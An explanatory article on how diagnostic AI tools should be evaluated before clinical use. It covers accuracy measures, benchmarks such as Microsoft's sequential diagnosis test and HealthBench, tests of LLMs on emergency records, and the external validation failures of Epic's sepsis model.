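# What evidence diagnostic AI needs before clinical use

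## Why a high test score may not help patients

A diagnostic assistant is software that suggests diagnoses, tests or a level of urgency to a clinician or a patient. Some look for signs of disease in scans. Others use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and can hold a conversation in ordinary language. Many of these tools now match or beat doctors on exam questions and written cases, but far fewer have been shown in a study to help real patients. Regulators and hospitals have to decide how much evidence of benefit to require before a tool enters routine care.

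### Three assistants

Lung cancer screening software is a typical example of AI that reads medical images. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* reviews products that analyse nodules, small spots on a lung scan that may be cancer. Such a program might mark each nodule and give the probability that it is cancer. A radiologist then looks at the scan and the marks and decides whether the patient needs a follow-up scan or a biopsy.

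In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence, an AI service that clinicians in the United States consult, became the first to answer every question correctly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of their queries, and treatment questions were more common. The Harvard study examined who uses the service and for what, but not what happens to the patients. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said that information on patient outcomes is still limited.

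*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a Boston clinic. Patients exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about the main complaint, took a history, and asked further questions to distinguish between the diagnoses it was considering. It then gave the patient a summary to correct and some possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also drafted a treatment plan, which the researchers withheld from both doctor and patient. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

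All three tools advise clinicians. A tool acts alone when its output decides the next step without a clinician's review, as when a program clears a normal scan that no radiologist will open. A clinician may catch an advisory tool's mistakes, but may also ignore its good advice. Neither can happen when a tool acts alone, so its own accuracy matters more. The same model can also be used in different roles. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that gives a clinician a measurement from one that sends an alert about a particular patient, and they ask for more evidence for the alert. They ask for the most evidence when an LLM writes the recommendation, and they argue that current evidence does not support routine use of such systems without a clinician in charge.

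### What the accuracy figures measure

Researchers judge whether a diagnosis is right by comparing it with a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of what the patient had, such as a biopsy or a later review of the records. When a tool flags patients for one disease, each patient falls into one of four groups. True positives have the disease and are flagged, false negatives have it but are missed, true negatives do not have it and are cleared, and false positives do not have it but are flagged.

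- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)
- Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A clinician looking at a flag usually wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all tested patients who have the disease. Writing *p* for prevalence:

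Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 10,000 patients.

| Share of patients who are ill | Ill and flagged | Healthy but flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | about 8% |

The tool is the same in every row. When only 1% of people are ill, a 10% error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than there are true cases. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart test with 80% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity, used in a group where a fifth of the people are ill. Its positive predictive value is 61.5%. In a group where 1% are ill, it would be about 6%.

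Researchers often build test sets with a large share of ill patients, whereas a random sample of people at screening would contain hardly any. A positive predictive value measured on such a test set will not hold in the clinic. A tool with a low predictive value can still be worth using. A flag that raises the chance of illness from 1% to 8% may well justify a second look at a scan, but it is a much weaker reason for surgery.

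Many tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the tool flags a patient. A lower cut-off finds more ill patients and raises more false alarms. Papers often report the AUC instead of choosing a cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is useful for comparing models, but it does not give the number of false alarms a clinic will face.

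These measures suit LLMs less well because LLMs tend to return a list of possible diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the final diagnosis appeared anywhere on AMIE's list and whether it was among the first three. A longer list is more likely to include the final diagnosis, but it also leaves the doctor with more wrong suggestions to rule out.

### From output to benefit

Suppose the accuracy figures are good and hold up in the clinic. Medical tests still rarely improve anyone's health directly, as *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* points out. Better accuracy has to lead to better diagnoses, and those to better treatment. For a diagnostic assistant that advises a clinician, the chain runs roughly like this:

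1. Someone enters the right information.
2. The clinician opens the tool.
3. The tool's advice is correct.
4. The clinician follows it.
5. Treatment changes.
6. The patient does better.

An exam question tests whether a model gives correct advice when someone has already picked out the relevant facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when ordinary people have to pick out those facts themselves. Given the full text of ten written cases, three LLMs named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. When members of the public described the same cases in their own words, the models named one in 66% to 73% of conversations. The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. So some of the loss came from incomplete descriptions or from models misreading them,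 and some came from people not using a correct suggestion they had been shown. The participants were neither ill nor clinicians, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the drop would probably be a different size for a doctor using a current tool. Both problems are still worth checking for in any tool.

High adoption is weak evidence that clinicians use a tool when it matters. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI at work, but mostly for documentation and summaries. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no particular reason to seek a second opinion from a colleague or from software.

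Clinicians also do not reliably follow the advice they get. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Kenyan trial of an LLM assistant, AI Consult. Clinicians fully followed its advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 serious alerts that experts reviewed.

An accurate test may not help patients if it doesn't change their treatment, or if the new treatment doesn't improve their health. Both problems are old ones in medicine, and the best examples don't involve AI. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) cites a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident but didn't change their treatment plans. Magnetic resonance imaging of the breast does change treatment. It finds extra tumours that conventional imaging misses, and surgeons often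 operate more extensively as a result, but it isn't clear that the larger operations help. Some women with false positive results also have biopsies, or even mastectomies, that they did not need. The extra cases that a more sensitive test finds may also differ from those in earlier treatment trials, so doctors can't assume that the treatment works equally well for them. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate but may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists.

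A tool can also help in ways the chain leaves out. Some back pain patients did slightly better after a scan even without a change of treatment, and researchers attributed this to reassurance. A tool no more accurate than current practice could still be worth having if it is faster or cheaper, or if it reaches people who have no doctor nearby. Its makers would then need evidence of the speed or access, which an exam score doesn't provide.

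An invented example shows how many patients can be lost between detecting an illness and improving the outcome. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have a serious illness that the clinician would miss. The tool could flag 60 of them, but clinicians open it in only 70% of visits, which leaves 42. They act on half of those flags, which leaves 21. Treatment improves the outcome for a fifth of these patients, or about 4 people.

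With these numbers, a perfect model that flagged all 100 patients would help 7. The original model would help about 8 if clinicians acted on every correct flag, so improving how clinicians use the tool would help slightly more patients than improving the model. But clinicians can't tell in advance which flags are correct. If the tool also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 9,900 patients, and clinicians open it and act on its flags at the same rates as before, about 350 people would get unnecessary follow-up. That number would double if clinicians acted on every flag. These estimates also depend on clinicians opening the tool as often for the missed cases as for the rest, which is doubtful for the reason above.

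### Which studies test which links

Researchers can use several kinds of study, each covering different steps between a high test score and a benefit to patients. New tools usually go through them in roughly this order, though many skip some.

| Kind of study | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | The tool answers case descriptions that someone has prepared | Whether the advice is correct |
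| Past records | The tool processes data from patients whose diagnosis doctors already know | Whether the advice is correct on data from real care |
| Silent trial | The tool runs on current patients while staff cannot see its output | Whether the right information reaches the tool, and whether its advice is correct |
| Reader study | Clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the tool | Whether clinicians follow correct advice and resist wrong advice, in test conditions |
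| LLM experiment on test cases | People question an LLM about a patient from a written case | Whether people enter the right information and use the answer |
| Supervised first use | Real patients or clinicians use the tool while someone watches for harm | Whether the information and advice hold up in care, with early signs of whether staff use them |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the tool | The whole chain at once, if the researchers measure patients' health |

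That last condition rules out many trials. Measuring health outcomes takes time and large numbers of patients, and an effect on 4 people in 10,000 is extremely hard to detect. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the patient's health, such as a change in treatment. Staub and colleagues accept this if the test is more accurate than current practice and there are good grounds to think the change in treatment helps. They rate a randomised comparison of treatment decisions above the more common "before-after" study, in which a doctor writes down a treatment plan before seeing the test result and another after. Doctors may be less careful with the first plan because they know they can revise it, which would exaggerate the test's effect on their decisions.

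If patients in a randomised trial do no better with the tool, the result does not show which step in the process failed, unless the researchers also recorded how often clinicians opened the tool and what they did with its advice.

### What researchers have published

Most published work is near the top of that table. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count for image readers. The review searched for papers on 173 products certified for sale in the European Union and sorted them on a six-level scale similar to the chain: technical feasibility, accuracy of the software by itself, effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, effect on treatment, effect on the patient, and cost to society. Of the 421 papers it added to an earlier review, 57% measured the accuracy of the software by itself. About 24% reached any of the four higher levels,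 much the same share as in the earlier review. Since that 24% includes reader studies, the share that measured patients' health is presumably smaller. Only 16% of the papers were prospective, meaning they followed patients who enrolled after the study began.

The evidence looks a little better when counted by product. The share of products with evidence at one of the higher levels rose from 18% in 2020 to 31% in 2023, but 34% still had no peer-reviewed paper. The search stopped in March 2023, before the results of some large breast-screening studies came out.

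*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) covers a wider field up to April 2026. Only 13 of its 275 records (4.7%) measured effects on workflow or the process of care. Xu and colleagues deliberately favoured prospective studies, reviews and reports of tools in use, so the records are not a census of the field. If anything, this makes the low figure more striking, because one would expect to find such measurements in those papers.

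There is even less evidence for LLMs. Babu and colleagues cite a synthesis that screened 4,609 papers from 2022 to 2025. Few used data from real patients, and 19 were prospective randomised controlled trials. The synthesis covered clinical uses of LLMs in general, so probably fewer than 19 trials tested whether LLMs help with diagnosis.

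## Tests on written cases and simulated patients

A vignette is a written description of a patient's case that serves as a test question. To build a test, researchers pick cases with a settled diagnosis, usually from a journal, a textbook or an exam, and decide which facts the model will see. In most tests, the model sees the complaint, history, examination findings and test results all at once. *DxDirector* points out that doctors rarely start a real visit with all this information. They often have only a vague complaint to go on.

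Marking is easy when the model picks from a list of answers, but free text takes judgement. One doctor may write "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's inner lining, while another also names the bacterium, and the marker must decide whether the difference matters. The designers must also choose how many guesses to allow. Doctors can mark the answers, but they are slow and expensive, so many tests now use another LLM with a written marking guide.

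Some tests present the facts of a case in stages. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, the models named three possible diagnoses from the patient's history, then received the results of further medical tests and gave a final answer. The early list matters because it guides what a doctor checks next, and it seems harder to get right than the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues found that LLMs were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the possibilities, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Even in a staged test, the researchers choose which results to supply, so the score doesn't reflect whether the model would order useful medical tests or useless ones.

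### Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Microsoft built a test in which the model has to gather the facts itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 consecutive teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Earlier studies with this journal's cases, including one of OpenAI's o1-preview, gave the model all the facts at once. Here the model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

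A second LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It answers specific questions and releases a test result only if the model has ordered that test by name. Published cases leave out many tests that a doctor might reasonably order. At first the gatekeeper replied that these results were unavailable, but this hinted that the model was pursuing the wrong diagnosis, so the researchers had the gatekeeper make up plausible results that fit the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

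The benchmark also adds up the cost of each case. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list. This penalises a model that orders every test, although the total excludes pain, risk and waiting time.

At the end, a third LLM, the judge, compares the answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A score of 4 means the answer names the right disease but misses a detail, and the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

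Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), instructs an existing LLM to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

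Over all 304 cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850. MAI-DxO running on o3 reached about 80% for roughly $2,400. It reached 85.5% for $7,184 when several panels worked on each case and another chose the best answer. Twenty-one generalist doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 newest cases without access to search engines, LLMs or other online medical sources. They were right 19.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2,963.

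The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that, for this version, the researchers also tested doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, and added scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions. The 2026 figures below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

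| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases: MAI-DxO | 80% to 85.5% | 83% |
| Journal cases: doctors without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Journal cases: doctors with references | not tested | 36% |
| Emergency cases: MAI-DxO | not tested | 80% |
| Emergency cases: doctors | not tested | 47% |

The preprint's abstract described MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as generalist doctors. The ratio falls to about 2.3 against doctors with references and is 1.7 on emergency cases, though these gaps are still large.

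Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with a short, plain prompt, according to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). MAI-DxO added only about four points, though it cut the cost by about $3,000 a case. With the newer GPT-5.5, which did worse than GPT-5 on the plain prompt, MAI-DxO raised accuracy from 72% to almost 87%. A score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and a hospital that buys the same model with different instructions may get a different result.

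### Marked conversations and patient actors

A diagnosis is only part of what a patient needs from a conversation. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests the rest of the reply as well. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped to write a separate marking guide for each. A guide lists things that a good reply should include, with points for each, and faults that lose points. Another LLM, GPT-4.1, decides which items the reply meets. The score for a conversation is:

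Score = points earned, minus any lost for faults ÷ the most points a reply could earn

Suppose a guide gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for using plain language, and subtracts 8 for recommending a useless remedy. A reply that urges an ambulance and asks about the pain, but also recommends the remedy and is full of jargon, scores (10 + 5 − 8) ÷ 20, or 35%.

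At release, o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o 32%. On a subset of 1,000 especially hard conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% in August 2025. These percentages do not measure how often a model gets the diagnosis right, since many of the conversations do not call for one. The earlier turns of each conversation are fixed, and the model writes only the last reply. That reply can earn points for including a good question, but the test ends before the question is answered.

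Google's researchers used live conversations to test AMIE, the chatbot that later took histories at the Boston clinic. Actors played patients from 159 scenarios and exchanged typed messages with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. Specialists then rated the conversations and the lists of diagnoses. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2025, AMIE was more accurate than the doctors, and the specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors preferred it on 25 of their 26 measures, which covered qualities such as empathy.

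A later AMIE study examined treatment over several visits. It compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 scenarios and found AMIE's management plans non-inferior, meaning not worse than the doctors' by more than a margin set in advance.

Actors can test whether the model can get a history from a person who talks like a patient, which a gatekeeper cannot. But actors follow a script based on a predetermined illness, while real patients forget dates, contradict themselves and sometimes have two conditions at once. Typed chat also suits an LLM better than it suits doctors, who are used to seeing and examining their patients.

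### Why the scores may not carry over to a clinic

Journals choose cases that doctors can learn from, so unusual illnesses and misleading symptoms are far more common in them than in a waiting room. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was finding "zebras", medical slang for rare diseases, but failing to recognise "horses", the common ones. In the emergency cases, its lead over doctors shrank from 47 points to 33, which suggests that it can diagnose common diseases too, though with a smaller advantage. The panel of five doctors, however, seems to help only with rare diseases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on emergency cases with or without it, as Сизов reports. Microsoft's researchers replied that accuracy gains shrink as models approach the ceiling, and that the panel is also meant to reduce costs, but in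 the emergency cases it made little difference to the cost.

The writer of a case has also already done much of the work of separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters, in a report carried by KSL. His team's benchmark partly addresses this problem by making the model ask for most of the facts, but the opening lines are still a summary. One case begins with a man who has fever and respiratory failure, cloudy areas on his lung images and a haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. A hospital file might contain dozens of results, and whoever wrote the opening lines picked out this one, presumably knowing the diagnosis. Such help matters, because the models that Bean and colleagues tested did much worse when members of the public had to pick out the facts.

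The gatekeeper's invented results may make the cases even tidier. Nori and colleagues print a full transcript about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness. MAI-DxO proposed Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, as a possible diagnosis. It described what a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones would show if that was right, then ordered both. The gatekeeper, which had access to the diagnosis, made up both results, and both closely matched the description. In a hospital, the biopsy might have missed the diseased tissue or come back unclear. The review of 508 replies doesn't settle whether the invented results were too clean, because the reviewers were checking for leaked hints.

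None of the 304 journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. The same problem affects a study by Yu and colleagues, which *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* reviews. The researchers gave LLMs photographs of 128 patients who all had oral lichen planus, an inflammatory disease of the mouth. ChatGPT-4o recognised the disease in 76 of them, and in 99 after the researchers described its typical features. The model may have become better at recognising the disease, or it may just have become more likely to answer "lichen planus". A program that gave that answer to every photograph would have scored 100%, but it would be useless in a clinic where most patients have something else.

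Another worry is that some of the journal's cases may have ended up in the models' training data, despite its paywall. To guard against this, Microsoft kept the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 hidden from its developers until they had finished the design. Most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended. If memorisation explained the high scores, accuracy should have dropped on the new cases, but one version of MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on them, against 81.9% on all 304. With only 56 cases, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but this is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation.

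That defence stops working as models are updated, though. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so cases from 2024 and 2025 could well be in its training data. It scored 72% on the plain prompt, lower than GPT-5, so it does not appear to have been reciting memorised answers. Still, to rule that out, test makers will need new cases for each generation of models.

Doctors in these comparisons often work under worse conditions than they would at their jobs. In the 2025 study, they could not consult references or colleagues, and the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban search engines, since doctors could have found the published cases online. In the 2026 comparison, access to references raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, but the comparison still left out the specialists and teams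 who would normally handle such patients. Nori and colleagues argue that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital. The comparison they ran is close to the right one for a rural clinic with one generalist, but it is not very informative for a teaching hospital.

Finally, an LLM marks the answers. In Microsoft's preprint the judge was o3, which also powered the system that it was marking, so the two might share the same mistakes. The judge did have the published diagnosis in front of it, which limits the scope for this. Physicians at Microsoft also marked 112 answers themselves, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors, and disagreed with the judge on five. In four of those five they thought that the judge had been too strict. The researchers summarised the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which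 corrects for agreement by luck:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.87 for the doctors' answers and 0.70 for MAI-DxO's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The lower figure makes agreement look worse than it was, because when nearly every answer is right, two markers will agree most of the time by chance, and even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Errors by the judge are far too rare to explain a gap of 60 points between the system and the doctors, but they could matter when two models are only a few points apart.

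HealthBench depends more heavily on its grader, GPT-4.1, because it has no published diagnoses to check replies against. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion.

### What a written test can settle

A written case is easier than a real one in most ways. The facts are clear, there is no time pressure and there is only one patient to consider. A model that fails on common illnesses under these conditions is very unlikely to do better in a clinic, so a hospital can rule it out without putting anyone at risk. In the lichen planus study, Claude Opus at first recognised only 19 of the 128 cases, which is too few however well it might do on photographs of healthy mouths.

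The same example shows the limits of a failing score. Claude Opus recognised 64 once the researchers described the disease, so the original failure was evidence against the model only as it was first instructed, and better instructions fixed part of it. Failing on rare journal cases is also weaker grounds for rejecting a tool, since one that misses Erdheim-Chester disease may still be good at spotting pneumonia.

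Written tests are also a cheap way to compare versions. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 a case, or about $46 for all 304. The doctors in their study spent about 150 hours on 764 attempts. A developer can therefore repeat the test with the model after every update, which would be impossible with a randomised trial. Small differences between versions should still be treated with caution. On the 304 cases, MAI-DxO's standard version beat o3 alone by 3.3 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

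## Tests on past records and silent running

Hospital records include the ordinary patients that journal cases leave out. A test on these records is retrospective, meaning it uses data from before the study began. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output.

### Setting up a test on records

If researchers pick only patients with complete files and clear diagnoses, the test will be easier than real clinical work. It is better to include everyone who arrived in a set period, or to draw a random sample. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, for example, covers consecutive patients at a hospital in Shenzhen from April 2025 to March 2026. Like the journal cases, though, this sample includes no healthy people, so researchers can't use it to measure false alarms.

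Researchers also have to choose the moment at which the model must answer, and remove everything that staff recorded later. A tool that helps a nurse decide who should be seen first will have a short note and a few measurements, but not that evening's scan or the diagnosis code from discharge. Filtering by time stamp isn't fully reliable, because doctors sometimes write notes hours after the events they describe.

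Extra information can raise scores a lot. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), ten LLMs averaged 91.0% accuracy when given the complete case, but only 74.2% when they had to work forward without it. In an earlier version of the experiment, they scored 86.5% when given facts that a model had selected after learning the diagnosis. The set-ups differed, so the 12-point gap between 86.5% and 74.2% is only a rough guide to how much hindsight helps.

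Finally, someone has to decide what each patient really had. In the Shenzhen study, three intensive care specialists did this without seeing the models' answers, which might have swayed them. For tissue samples, researchers can ask several experts to agree on a diagnosis, run extra laboratory tests or wait to see what happens to the patient, as Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Time for Pathology AI*.

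### OpenAI's o1 on emergency charts

The best-known recent test of an LLM on records appeared in *Science* in April 2026. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) first tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, on written cases. On 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 52% of the time. The model also did well on smaller sets of cases that doctors had answered in earlier studies.

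| Written test | o1-preview | Doctors without an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases: answers with a perfect score for explaining the reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (trainees) |
| 5 cases about treatment and next steps: median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases: median score | 97% | 74% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. o1-preview was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss. In an emergency, listing those may matter more than explaining an answer well.

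The researchers then used real charts from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* describes how they drew a random sample of patients who came in during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. Two senior doctors read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and decided the final diagnosis.

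The full o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two other senior doctors each gave up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the visit. At triage, they had the nurse's note, the main complaint, and basic facts such as age and blood pressure. At the second point, they also had the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, along with scans and laboratory results, and at the third they also had the admitting team's notes. The two doctors who had settled the diagnoses marked the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The published version covers 76 patients, and the table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

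| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the better doctor was right for 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients. The markers could rarely tell a model's list from a doctor's, so favouritism is unlikely to explain o1's lead. They gave a list the same quality score only 54% of the time before discussing it.

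This is good evidence that o1 could suggest diagnoses from messy hospital notes at least as well as a senior doctor reading the same notes. In a Chinese study of 154 emergency patients, *Performance evaluation of large language models*, DeepSeek-V3 also did better than junior doctors, naming the main diagnosis 90.0% of the time against their 77.5%. But the two Boston doctors whom o1 beat were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they never met the patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to give a second opinion from written notes, not to manage a patient.

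Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that a correct list of diagnoses isn't enough to decide either. The sample also left out everyone who went home, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

The researchers call for prospective trials because their study tested the model alone. This matters because, in their own comparison figures, GPT-4 had scored 92% by itself on the six unpublished cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%. In DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), Brodeur said of the models, "It's time to put them into the hands of a physician." He wants to know whether doctors make better decisions with the models than with their usual resources.

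### When the chart contains the answer

By the time the Boston patients were admitted, their charts included a doctor's assessment and plan, so a model could have scored well by repeating the doctor's favoured diagnosis. That makes 81.6% a poor estimate of how o1 would do without a doctor's work to build on. For a tool that gives advice before the doctor has seen the patient, the triage score of 67.1% is more relevant, though even that may be a little high because the triage data included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. Access to the doctor's notes doesn't explain o1's lead, since the two comparison doctors read the same notes and the lead was larger at triage, before any doctor had written anything.

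A model can also pick up clues from treatment. If it learns that patients on antibiotics often turn out to have a serious infection, it will look accurate, but it may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects one.

Records have the opposite problem when nobody suspected the disease. A patient whom doctors never tested usually counts as healthy. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and doctors test 80 of them. A tool flags 60 of those 80, and 10 of the 20 whom doctors didn't test. Its true sensitivity is 70%, but it appears to be 75% in the records (60 of 80). The other 10 correct flags also count as false alarms in the records, although the tool could have helped those patients most. Researchers can reduce this error by following patients for longer or by testing a sample of those who were presumed healthy, but both are expensive.

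### Moving to another hospital

Developers usually train a model on some of their records and keep the rest for testing. Testing on these held-out records shows whether the model has learned something beyond the patients it was trained on, provided no patient appears in both sets. If one scan of a woman's lungs is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may do well on the second partly because it was trained on the first.

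Even a clean held-out sample comes from the same scanners, forms and neighbourhoods as the training data. Fazilati and colleagues therefore recommend testing on patients from a later period and on data from other hospitals, which is called external validation. Performance often drops because of dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A new hospital may treat older or sicker patients, or its clerks may use diagnosis codes differently. In pathology, Yousef and colleagues point to differences in how laboratories preserve, stain and scan tissue. Software can even out some colour differences, but it can't make up for diseases missing from the training data.

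Dataset shift can also spoil a model's calibration, which is the match between the risks it predicts and how often the disease occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should be ill. If only 10 are, the model is overstating the danger. The AUC can't reveal this mistake, because halving every patient's predicted risk leaves their order unchanged. One measure that can is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

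Brier score = average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one

In this example, predicting 20% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.10, and predicting the correct 10% gives 0.09. The Brier score also depends on how well the model separates ill patients from healthy ones, so researchers usually plot predicted risks against actual rates as well.

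### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals learned about external validation from a sepsis prediction tool they were already using. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

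Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the cut-off they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis.

Doctors would have learned nothing new from many of those 843 alerts. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

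The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains how the two sets of figures could differ so much. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill in different ways. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

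The model tested at Michigan has had AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools in general performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own.

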